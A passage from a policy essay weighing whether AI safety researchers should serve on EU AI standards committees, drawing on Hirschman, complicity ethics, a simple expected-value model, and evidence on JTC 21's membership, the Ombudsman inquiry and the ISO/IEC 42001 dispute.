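Writing the conditions down early helps, because staying for one more meeting nearly always looks reasonable later. After two years of meetings, a member has friends in the room and has spent hundreds of hours on the draft, and there is usually another round of comments in which a lost clause might be restored.

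### When a threat to leave works

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave can strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone they might lose. The two academics who threatened to leave the EU expert group got it to cut its section on long-term risks without having to leave.

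A threat to leave works only if the other members believe it and would lose something if it were carried out. Safety researchers can easily meet the first condition, since most have other work to return to. The second is harder to meet, because a standards body does not lose sales when an expert resigns, and there is no rival European standard to switch to. The body may still lose a good drafter and find it harder to claim that it has reconciled all the interests concerned. A researcher who has written much of the usable text therefore has more leverage than one who has mainly raised objections.

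Easy exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality, and who would have been the most effective critics, are often the first to leave. Washington Monthly gives the example of private schools, which drew away the parents who would otherwise have pushed hardest for better public ones. It also quotes Hirschman's point that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer "limited opportunities for exit" to people whose complaints are awkward. European standards bodies are close to a monopoly, because national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards. A chair who finds a critic tiresome might welcome that critic's move to an advisory panel with no drafting role.

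Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment, so that voice, the attempt to change a group from within, has time to work. Standards committees demand a lot of it. Some interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because people who couldn't attend regularly would reopen topics on which the group had nearly agreed. A researcher who treats the seat as a short trial may also come to be seen as slowing the work. And if a newcomer needs 18 months to become comfortable with the process, a researcher who commits to leaving after six months without progress will almost certainly fail.

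Hirschman at first treated voice as burdensome and exit as mostly free of burdens. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he discussed situations in which the burden of voice becomes a benefit. This can happen in committee work, which brings contacts, invitations and a sense of being useful, whether or not the text improves. These rewards can keep a researcher on the committee long after the agreed date, which is a good reason to give a copy of the conditions to someone outside it.

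### Complicity

Even if the threat works poorly, researchers must still decide whether it is acceptable to lend their names to a text they expect to be bad. Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin examined such cases in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), written partly with humanitarian aid in mind. In a précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. In their account, people who commit the wrong together are not merely complicit but "co-principals," and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect are not complicit, even if they associate with wrongdoers.

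An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, sets out their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew both that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. Contribution includes how necessary the person's part was, how close it was to the harm, and whether they could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the person wanted what the wrongdoers wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but has no responsibility in this sense, so the teller's blame is zero.

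A committee member who expects to lose bears a high degree of responsibility, because nobody forces researchers to join and someone who predicted a weak text cannot plead ignorance later. Such a member shares almost none of the purpose behind a weak standard, but that removes only the part of the blame that depends on shared purpose. A member who wanted a strong standard can still be to blame for helping a weak one succeed.

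It is harder to judge how serious the wrongdoing is, or whether there is any. If the company experts honestly believe that the text is adequate, a weak standard may do serious harm without anyone having done wrong, so safety researchers who took part would not be complicit in wrongdoing. A charge of complicity requires something more, such as members who know that a clause will let dangerous systems through and keep it for that reason.

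The researcher has most control over contribution. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong depends on it in every "suitably nearby possible world", and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it in only some of the ways it could happen. A single researcher's name is almost never essential to a European standard, but it might be potentially essential if the other independent experts left and the chair could point only to the one who remained. Leaving before the enquiry distances the researcher from the final text, and publicly criticising the standard may undo some of the credibility the researcher has already lent it. Conditions can therefore reduce the researcher's blame, but they don't make the wrong itself less bad.

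Drafting a standard carries more moral risk than attending meetings. A member who writes clauses and stays silent when the chair declares consensus starts to look like a co-principal, because the text is partly their own. Leaving does not cancel that earlier work. In the summary's example, someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is still complicit in it. A researcher who resigns after making a weak draft clearer and more respectable is in a similar position.

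Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity can be the lesser evil. Aid workers may have to supply a warlord to reach people who would otherwise starve. But the workers should not deny having done wrong on the grounds that their "intentions are pure". By the same reasoning, a researcher could stay for the sake of one good clause while saying openly that the rest of the standard is bad.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

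A member might answer that none of this matters, because the standard would come out the same without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). One of his main examples is a scientist who thinks their country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover judged actions by their consequences, and on that view, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) puts it, an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. He replied that people often overlook the difference they make.

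Sometimes one person's participation makes very little difference. In Glover's story, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of 100 bowls. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm builds up by degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it, in this case a hundredth. *Against the no-difference argument* (2023) also challenges the excuse that one person's contribution makes no difference, using a case of 1,000 people who each turn up a "discomfort machine" by a step too small for its victim to feel.

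According to Glover, elections are different because they have a sharp threshold. A vote that does not tip the result has no effect on who wins.

A committee's credibility could follow either pattern. If each of 20 independent experts makes the committee look a little more balanced, each is responsible for about a twentieth of the added trust, even if the other 19 would have joined anyway. If credibility depends on a threshold number of experts, as in the earlier boycott example, most of the 20 add nothing to it.

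Glover also pointed to side effects. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research if he or she joins, whereas a refusal on principle may slightly improve the moral climate. The scientist could take the job and keep campaigning against weapons research, but many people would see that as hypocrisy. The charge of hypocrisy applies somewhat differently to standards committees, because an insider's criticism can be better informed, as Metzinger's was. Someone who refuses can also look for more useful work, and safety researchers usually have some available.

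Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. A party that loses votes looks less likely to win and then loses more. Similarly, one well-known researcher's resignation might make the next one easier, and one acceptance might bring in others. Glover warned that nobody can reliably predict where a spiral starts. He also accepted that side effects do not always count against taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it.

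Researchers who excuse their part in writing a standard by saying it makes no difference have to show that it changes neither the standard's wording nor its reputation. They may be right that the wording would be identical without them and still be wrong about the reputation.

### Integrity

Bernard Williams thought that consequences alone don't settle whether someone should take part in work they oppose. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he described George, a chemist who opposes chemical warfare but badly needs work. An older colleague can get George a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research harder. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, would tell George to accept, but Williams thought they were wrong.

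Williams objected partly to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his other case, a captain is about to have 20 captives shot but offers to free 19 if Jim, a visitor, will shoot one. If Jim refuses and the captain says "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. A similar reply applies to the claim that absent researchers leave the drafting to industry, since the people who write a weak clause have chosen to write it. That does not clear the researcher completely. Williams thought that the utilitarians were probably right about Jim, and that Jim could not call the deaths none of his business.

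Williams understood integrity as acting from one's deepest commitments. He thought it absurd to demand that people drop a commitment on which they have built their lives just because other people's plans have changed which action would have the best outcome. Most committee work does not require this, since a researcher who argues for a better clause and loses has still acted on their convictions. The objection has more force if a delegate must present a national position that they consider dangerous, or if the convenor asks the defeated expert to draft the weak wording. Researchers can refuse such tasks in advance, so that they do not have to reconsider each time the group offers a compromise.

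Glover replied that people who refuse to take part in order to avoid doing wrong themselves may harm others by refusing. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover thought one could admire the character of people who refuse and still think they chose wrongly. His reply is strongest against a researcher who had a real chance of improving the standard, because one who was almost certain to fail would do others little harm by refusing.

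Glover also warned that a scientist who takes the weapons job planning to work slowly has to keep deceiving colleagues, and that the habit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life. A researcher who joins a committee with a secret plan to discredit it runs the same risk, which is a reason to tell colleagues about any conditions for taking part.

### Settled matters in the committee, frontier matters elsewhere

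The choice of committee also matters. The Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi would leave the newest technical problems to faster organizations that partner with the traditional standards bodies.

Part of their reason is that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, while developers update large language models frequently. The other part is that standards bodies need consensus, which experts on new problems may not have. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in language models, where even the legal tests differ between countries. Under a US rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favored group's. One interviewee said that following a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK.

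Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which give rules and processes, from technical specifications, which give detailed requirements. A shipping container needs only a standard. For an advanced AI model, the standard might require an evaluation, and a technical specification from a body such as the engineering consortium MLCommons would supply the test.

Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the old standards bodies altogether, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. But internet companies needed shared protocols for their own products, and AI companies have no such need for safety standards. Roberts and Ziosi also considered faster procedures inside ISO, but thought these would still be too slow and might weaken the consensus process that gives ISO's standards their value.

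On this view, researchers who know about risk management or record-keeping should sit on JTC 21 or SC 42, where they can argue from established methods. Researchers who design tests for dangerous abilities in the newest models should work at an AI safety institute or a consortium that writes specifications. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI already have formal liaisons with ISO and IEC's AI committees, so their work can reach the standards.

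This division is sensible, but it does not solve the legitimation problem, because some of the faster organizations are industry consortia, and a safety researcher's name can make their documents look trustworthy too. Roberts and Ziosi warn that overlapping bodies let companies choose the rules they prefer. They did not design their single case study to represent every area of AI.

Someone also has to decide which science is settled, and a company that dislikes a requirement can say that the science behind it is immature. The committee's general wording determines whether anyone has to use the frontier tests. If a standard asks only for "appropriate testing", a provider can choose an easy test and ignore the good one. So the committee needs someone who understands frontier testing, at least while it writes that clause.

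### A worked model

A simple calculation shows where supporters and critics of participation disagree. Let *p* be the chance that the researcher improves the standard, and *G* the resulting gain. Let *c* be how much the researcher's presence raises the chance that people accept a weak standard instead of something stronger, and *H* the resulting loss. Taking part is worthwhile if *pG* is greater than *cH*.

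Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.15, *G* is 20 and *H* is 40, with gains and losses in the same units. If *c* is 0.05, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 2, so the researcher should join. If *c* is 0.10, the expected loss rises to 4 and the researcher should stay away. Because *H* is twice *G*, joining is worthwhile only if *p* is more than twice *c*, which here means *c* must be below 0.075. Few people could estimate *c* precisely enough to tell which side of that threshold it falls on.

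| Quantity | What it depends on | Later section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Whether committees accept outsiders' proposals | "Whether outside experts change what a standard says" |
| *G* | How much safer the changed wording makes AI systems | "Whether outside experts change what a standard says" |
| *c* | Whether a researcher's name affects trust in the text | "Whether a researcher's presence makes a weak standard more trusted" |
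| *H* | What the weak text displaces and how far it shields companies | "Whether conforming to a weak standard protects a company" |

Both *p* and *c* are measured against what the committee would be if the researcher stayed away, in which case another expert might take the seat. The model leaves out the researcher's time and anything learned from the work. It also leaves out Williams's objection. A researcher who refuses on principle to draft a dangerous clause will still refuse if the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 2.

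Public criticism could change both sides of the calculation. Suppose it halves *c* from 0.10 to 0.05, but annoys the other members enough to lower *p* from 0.15 to 0.12. The seat is then worth taking, with 2.4 in favor and 2 against. If *p* falls to 0.09 instead, the figure in favor drops to 1.8 and the seat is no longer worth taking.

A rule for leaving helps because the researcher can learn about *p* by attending. Suppose half of all committees are open to outside argument, with *p* at 0.28, and half are closed, with *p* at 0.02, so the average is still 0.15. If *c* is 0.10, a researcher who joins and never leaves should expect a gain of 3 and a loss of 4.

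Now suppose the researcher can recognize a closed committee and leave before the enquiry, and that leaving early cuts *c* to 0.02. An open committee then offers a gain of 5.6 against a loss of 4, and a closed one brings a loss of 0.8 and no gain. The average gain is 2.8 and the average loss is 2.4, so joining is better than not joining.

But this works only if leaving takes the credibility away. If the standards body can keep citing the researcher's contribution, *c* stays at 0.10 in the closed committee too. The average is then 2.8 against 4, slightly worse than never leaving. The evidence on this is in "Whether members can dissent effectively from inside" and "What happened when experts stayed away or walked out".

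## Whether a researcher's presence makes a weak standard more trusted

In the worked model, *c* is how much a researcher's presence raises the chance that people accept a weak standard instead of something stronger. Those people differ greatly in what they know. Most of the public will never see a technical standard. Other experts can read the draft during the public enquiry, and European Commission officials read it before deciding whether to cite it. A researcher's name might sway some of these audiences but not others.

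### The public

Political scientists study this kind of effect with survey experiments. They give randomly chosen groups different accounts of who helped make a rule, then ask how acceptable the rule is. In 2013 Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found in such experiments that civil society's involvement tended to make global environmental governance more acceptable to the public.

This supports the basic idea behind the legitimation argument, that people care who took part. It is weaker evidence that a safety researcher's presence on JTC 21 would make its standards more trusted. Every respondent in an experiment sees who took part, but few people would look up who wrote a standard on quality management, and JTC 21's membership list is not public anyway. Many people also already have views on environmental groups but may never have heard of a nonprofit that works on AI risk, so its name might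 not reassure them.

Involving civil society is also different from adding one more expert. If the public only cares whether any independent experts took part, a researcher who joins a dozen others barely increases trust in the standard.

A more relevant experiment would divide people into four groups and tell them about a standard for AI that screens job applicants. Two groups would learn that safety researchers helped write it. One of those groups, and one of the others, would also learn that a provider could comply without checking whether the system wrongly rejects qualified people. Suppose 50% approve of the standard when they know neither fact, 58% when they know only about the researchers, and 30% when they know only about the flaw. If 38% approve when they know both, the researchers' participation still adds eight points among people who know about the flaw. If 31% approve, it adds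 only one point. The second result would support joining and then criticizing the text in public, because the researchers' criticism would undo most of the credibility they had lent it.

Even a reliable eight-point effect on public approval would not be an estimate of *c*, because approval affects *c* only if it changes what lawmakers or officials do about the standard.

### Other experts

Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights protections. A human rights lawyer who joined a standards committee would add expertise but not legitimacy, because a private body does not gain a legislature's authority by recruiting better-qualified members.

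Two people who knew the process well spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, and neither took civil society's presence as a sign that the standards would be good. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organization BEUC, said that AI standards work had more participation than usual, but that the impact of this participation would be clear only after the votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" and the harm could still be there.

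A critical organization chose these critics to interview, so they may not be typical. Most experts are also laypeople on much of what a standard covers. A cybersecurity engineer can assess the clauses on attacks but may have to trust those on discrimination, and might well be reassured to hear that a specialist in discrimination had worked on them.

### How officials use participation

Officials cite participation as a sign of quality. In September 2025 the General Secretariat circulated a JTC 21 presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), to the Council working party where national governments discuss telecommunications and digital policy. In the slides, JTC 21 called the inclusion of various stakeholder views "crucial to achieving high quality standards" and said that businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs "collectively agree on the content". The delegates'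 trust matters because member states can object to a standard.

The slides gave no example of a clause that had improved because of who took part. They presented broad participation partly as a difficulty, since it takes time and had brought in many experts who were new to drafting standards. Other standards bodies make equally general claims. The *Diversity report 2026* (2026) from the W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, asserts that more diversity "brings higher quality results", but it covers gender and geography, not safety expertise.

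Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether it was risky to put standards on fundamental rights into the hands of private stakeholders. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that several stakeholder organizations and rights experts were taking part, "much more than for other product safety regulations". It named ANEC, ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit. It also pointed to safeguards that do not depend on who attends, such as its own assessment of each finished standard.

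That assessment is a good reason to think *c* is low where the Commission is the audience. The criteria that the European Commission described to the European Ombudsman concern what a standard contains, not who wrote it. ANEC has consumer experts in every JTC 21 working group, but Commission officials who had read the cybersecurity group's draft still found in 2025 that it did not meet the conditions for citation.

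The Commission does consider participation when it monitors the process. Its request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of stakeholders. A report could describe many grants and meetings without showing that any stakeholder's proposal had been accepted.

In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice emphasized official scrutiny, citing the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies and its duty to confirm that final drafts comply. A judge who follows this approach has little reason to ask which nonprofits attended.

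No standards body or AI company appears to have publicly presented a named AI safety organization's participation as an endorsement of a standard. In the closest case, the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness listed SaferAI in a newsletter, but only as an attendee of the Copenhagen plenary. CEN-CENELEC went further with ANEC, crediting its contribution when EN 18286 passed its vote, but ANEC is a general consumer group, not an AI safety organization.

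Companies may not have had much to advertise yet. The first AI Act standard came out only in July 2026, and the rules on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Companies will have more reason to mention the experts behind the standards once they start marketing their compliance.

### Two counts of the same committee

If officials defend a process by pointing to who took part, outsiders need a way to check who did. Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission have given different accounts of who sits on JTC 21, and neither has published a complete count.

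Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the 143 people on its list by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee. It added others whose involvement was clear from LinkedIn posts, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every person's membership.

Companies employed 54 of the 143, or 38%. The widely quoted figure of 55% also includes 24 people from consultancies. One reason to count consultants with industry is that they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Insiders also suspected that large companies hired consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies had no office. But some of the 24 may have had no such client, and the count does not show an industry majority without the consultants.

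The sample is also incomplete. Suppose JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the low end of the Commission's "more than 200", and all 143 people on the list belonged to it. If none of the 57 missing members worked for companies or consultancies, the industry share would be 39%. If they all did, it would be 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to list their role online. However, consultants, who sell their expertise, gain much more than civil servants from advertising a committee seat, which could have inflated the industry share.

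Press coverage left out some of these caveats. Euronews (2025) wrote of "the 143 members" taking part in the committee, as if the list were complete. It also reported at least three members from Google, whereas the investigators had found one current employee and two recent former employees.

Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at national AI committees, which decide how their countries vote. Only a few national standards bodies publish who takes part.

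| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 identified, mostly on LinkedIn | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer organizations than Philips has branches on the committee |

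Industry had a majority on all three national committees. This makes an industry majority on JTC 21 more plausible, since national bodies appoint most of its experts, although a national committee does not send all its members to JTC 21. For ISO and IEC, the most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general. The study found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants, and NGOs 3%.

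The Commission at first agreed, writing on 8 January 2025 that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but it added that it had no official figures. Its membership list did not show the experts' employers, so its statement may have rested on the impressions of officials who attended the meetings, and does little to confirm Corporate Europe Observatory's count. In the same reply, the Commission claimed without giving a number that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation.

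On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire to collect better data on the committee's diversity. The questions covered the interests people represented, their country and gender, how much time they gave to the work, and how well they knew the AI Act. The task group's December 2025 newsletter listed these topics but gave no results.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how many JTC 21 members represented industry, private consultancies,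 other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academic institutions.

In its February 2026 answer, the Commission repeated that it had no official statistics, but said that, according to the questionnaire, "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" represented more than half of the experts. This merged three of the Ombudsman's categories and added a fourth, "independents", that she had not asked about. The Commission gave no separate figure for industry or consultancies, and did not say how many people had responded or how the result fitted with the industry majority it had acknowledged a year earlier. The questionnaire results were on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

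Much depends on who counted as independent. The label would fit a retired engineer with no client, but it might also fit a self-employed consultant whom a company pays to attend. Even a company employee might have chosen it, because working-group experts formally serve in a personal capacity.

The two counts may not conflict, because both could describe the same 143 people. Corporate Europe Observatory's list has 23 people from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 whom it did not break down. If all 29 were public officials or independents, these groups would total 65 people, or 45% of the list. If only seven of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, the total would reach 72, just over half.

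Different response rates could also reverse the majority. Suppose a committee has 110 members from industry and 90 others. If 40% of the industry members and 60% of the others answer a questionnaire, there will be 44 responses from industry and 54 from the others, who will appear to be a 55% majority. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. The committee's membership may also have changed between the two counts.

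Neither count shows how many safety researchers take part. A safety researcher might appear under academia, civil society or public authorities, and those categories also include many people who do not work on AI risk. An official could truthfully cite a non-industry majority on a committee with no safety researchers.

### Why a head count does not measure influence

Even an accurate count of a committee's members would not show who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the text. If three of those five work for large companies, having 20 academics on the full committee instead of ten makes little difference to the drafting.

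The time each member gives also matters. If the 13 civil society members on Corporate Europe Observatory's list each gave five hours a week, their combined 65 hours would still be less than the 80 hours given by one of the company specialists whom Roberts and Ziosi's interviewee described. Such a specialist may be exceptional, but any survey would still count them as one person.

Some participants also have more influence than others. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. They must present their national committee's agreed position, but they can choose how. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object" or support a proposal without enthusiasm.

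The gap between membership and influence widened in October 2025, when the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups to finish six of its most delayed drafts. According to a November 2025 newsletter from the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, "already active experts" would make up these groups, and the working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. Some experts objected, and JTC 21's chair prepared a plan to take account of their concerns. A safety researcher in one of the small groups could have influence far beyond their share of the membership, while one who was left out would see the new text late but still count as a participant.

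A small group can also have more influence than its numbers suggest. Only seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 in February 2026, and they don't vote or draft. But the Commission can refuse to cite the standard, so committee members have good reason to listen to the officials.

### The Ombudsman's decision

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified how it monitors standards work and tries to include more groups. She still saw important issues to address on transparency, under which the complaint had raised JTC 21's composition. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

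Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also noted its work to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get more transparency from the standards bodies, and made a series of suggestions.

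The Commission can cite the finding of no maladministration, while its critics can cite the European Ombudsman's press release of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which led with the request for openness. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether JTC 21 is balanced or its standards are strong, and the summary gives no membership figures.

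Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would shut out AI providers' staff and deprive the committee of technical expertise it needs. Publishing affiliations would be a smaller step that would let outsiders check claims about who took part. It would not by itself reduce industry's share of the seats. Industry held half the seats on the EU expert group that wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines, even though critics could count them.

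A public list could raise or lower *c* for a safety researcher. It would put the researcher's name next to a weak standard, where a company or official could cite it, but it would also make the researcher's criticism more convincing, because readers could confirm that the researcher had been on the committee. If the list showed members' objections as well as their employers, it would be harder to pass off attendance as approval.

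## Whether outside experts change what a standard says

In the worked model, *p* is the chance that a safety researcher improves a standard and *G* is the resulting gain. Both depend on the standard's wording. A committee that disagrees about a safety requirement can soften the clause until nobody objects strongly enough to stop it, rather than reject it.

### How consensus softens a clause

By convention, "shall" in a standard marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider that ignores a "should" still conforms. The table shows three ways a committee could weaken a hypothetical draft clause on AI systems that screen job applicants.

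| Change | Stronger wording | Weaker wording | What a provider can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "should" | The provider shall test the system on applicants over 50. | The provider should test the system on applicants over 50. | Skip the test |
| A threshold becomes "appropriate" | The system shall wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants in any age group. | The system shall keep wrongful rejections at an appropriate level. | Choose its own limit |
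| A required result becomes a documented process | The provider shall not release a system that exceeds the limit. | The provider shall document how it decides whether to release the system. | Release a system that exceeds the limit and record the decision |

A company and a safety researcher can agree in good faith on a word like "appropriate" without agreeing on a limit. The company may accept the word because it expects to set the limit itself, and the researcher may accept it in the hope that regulators will read it strictly.

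An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42, told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements "cost industry a lot of money" and that ISO and IEC standards often remained recommendations because of lobbying by technology companies. JTC 21 is less able to settle for recommendations, since only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity. Companies that want the presumption therefore have to accept some "shall" clauses, but they can still press for the other two changes. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

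Vague wording also has legitimate causes. JTC 21's main standards have to cover very different uses of AI, and a 5% limit that suits one use may make no sense for another. In a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) concluded that standards bodies also keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, and recommended writing standards for particular uses, where a committee could be more precise.

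### A worked example with five members

Suppose five members must decide how many hours of outside testing the hiring system needs before release. Each has a minimum and a maximum number they will accept.

| Member | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | 0 | 40 |
| Small software firm | 10 | 70 |
| Consultant | 10 | 70 |
| Testing laboratory | 20 | 80 |
| Safety researcher | 30 | 100 |

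The large company's first draft requires 10 hours. The others raise the figure only until no one objects. Without the safety researcher, the final requirement is 20 hours, because the testing laboratory insists on that much. The researcher's participation raises it to 30.

A researcher who would settle for 20 changes nothing, because the laboratory has already insisted on that much. Insisting on 60 may also change nothing. The company will not go above 40, so the chair has to decide whose opposition counts. If the chair thinks the researcher does not speak for an important interest, the clause goes back to 20. If the chair takes both the researcher's and the company's objections seriously, the group may drop the clause or settle for "appropriate testing". Either way, the researcher would have done better to ask for 30, which is within the company's limit.

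The researcher can change the clause with evidence even when insisting on a change fails. If the researcher shows the company a cheaper way to test, and the company becomes willing to accept 60 hours, the clause can require 60 because everyone else would accept more.

Who writes the first draft matters too. Suppose the researcher writes it and asks for 70 hours. Only the large company objects, and the group lowers the figure until the company stops objecting, at 40. That is 20 hours more than in the company's draft, whereas refusing to go below 30 added 10. Companies are often better placed to write the first draft. Kris Shrishak, the standards participant from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and that companies with an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. JTC 21 also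 starts from international texts. Its 2024 progress dashboard listed editors for seven ISO and IEC standards, and six of those editors represented companies.

The law can influence a standard more than any member does. If the Commission would refuse to cite a standard that required less than 35 hours, and the members want the citation, the clause will require at least 35 hours whether or not the researcher attends.

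### How a minority can hold up a text

Consensus also protects a text from being weakened. In the example, the large company can block any figure above 40, and the safety researcher can block any figure below 30 if the chair treats that opposition as important. Reaching consensus can take a long time when members disagree about money or values. Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown in standard setting at the Internet Engineering Task Force between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial.

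Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness reported that Commission representatives at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations may be partly right. If expertise is scarce, a safety researcher who can draft well has more influence than one seat would suggest.

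Experts can block a weak clause only while the standards bodies are willing to wait. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC handed six late drafts to small drafting groups. Hennessy and Mügge called these measures unprecedented in *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study of how the EU steers standards bodies. A few other people could now rewrite a weak clause that a researcher had held up in a large working group, leaving the researcher little time to object.

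### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute over the content of an AI Act standard concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assess risks, choose controls, audit itself and keep improving. It shares a template with other ISO management standards, including the one for information security. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that this template makes it easier for a company to run several such standards as one system. That made ISO/IEC 42001 a convenient candidate for the AI Act's quality management requirement.

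ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk differently from the EU's AI Act. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organization's objectives. Although ISO/IEC 42001 requires organizations to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO understood risk as "organisational risk", whereas the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring system wrongly rejects older applicants, a company that considers only organizational risk might compare the cost of possible lawsuits with the savings on recruiters. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not they sue.

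The expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management project. CEN's agreement with ISO gave the proposal some support because it gives priority to international work, but only if the international standards meet European legal and market needs. Opponents in JTC 21 argued that this one did not. Hallensleben explained that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organization runs its processes, while the Act regulates products.

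JTC 21 eventually agreed to start its own project and go through the international text line by line, keeping the wording that fitted and changing the rest. The dispute delayed the start of this project by more than a year. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the Act and ruled it unsuitable.

The result was EN 18286. iTeh Standards has published part of the October 2025 draft, which defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. The definition in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also includes customers' expectations. The EN 18286 draft defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights. Under this definition, a company cannot offset that harm against its own profits.

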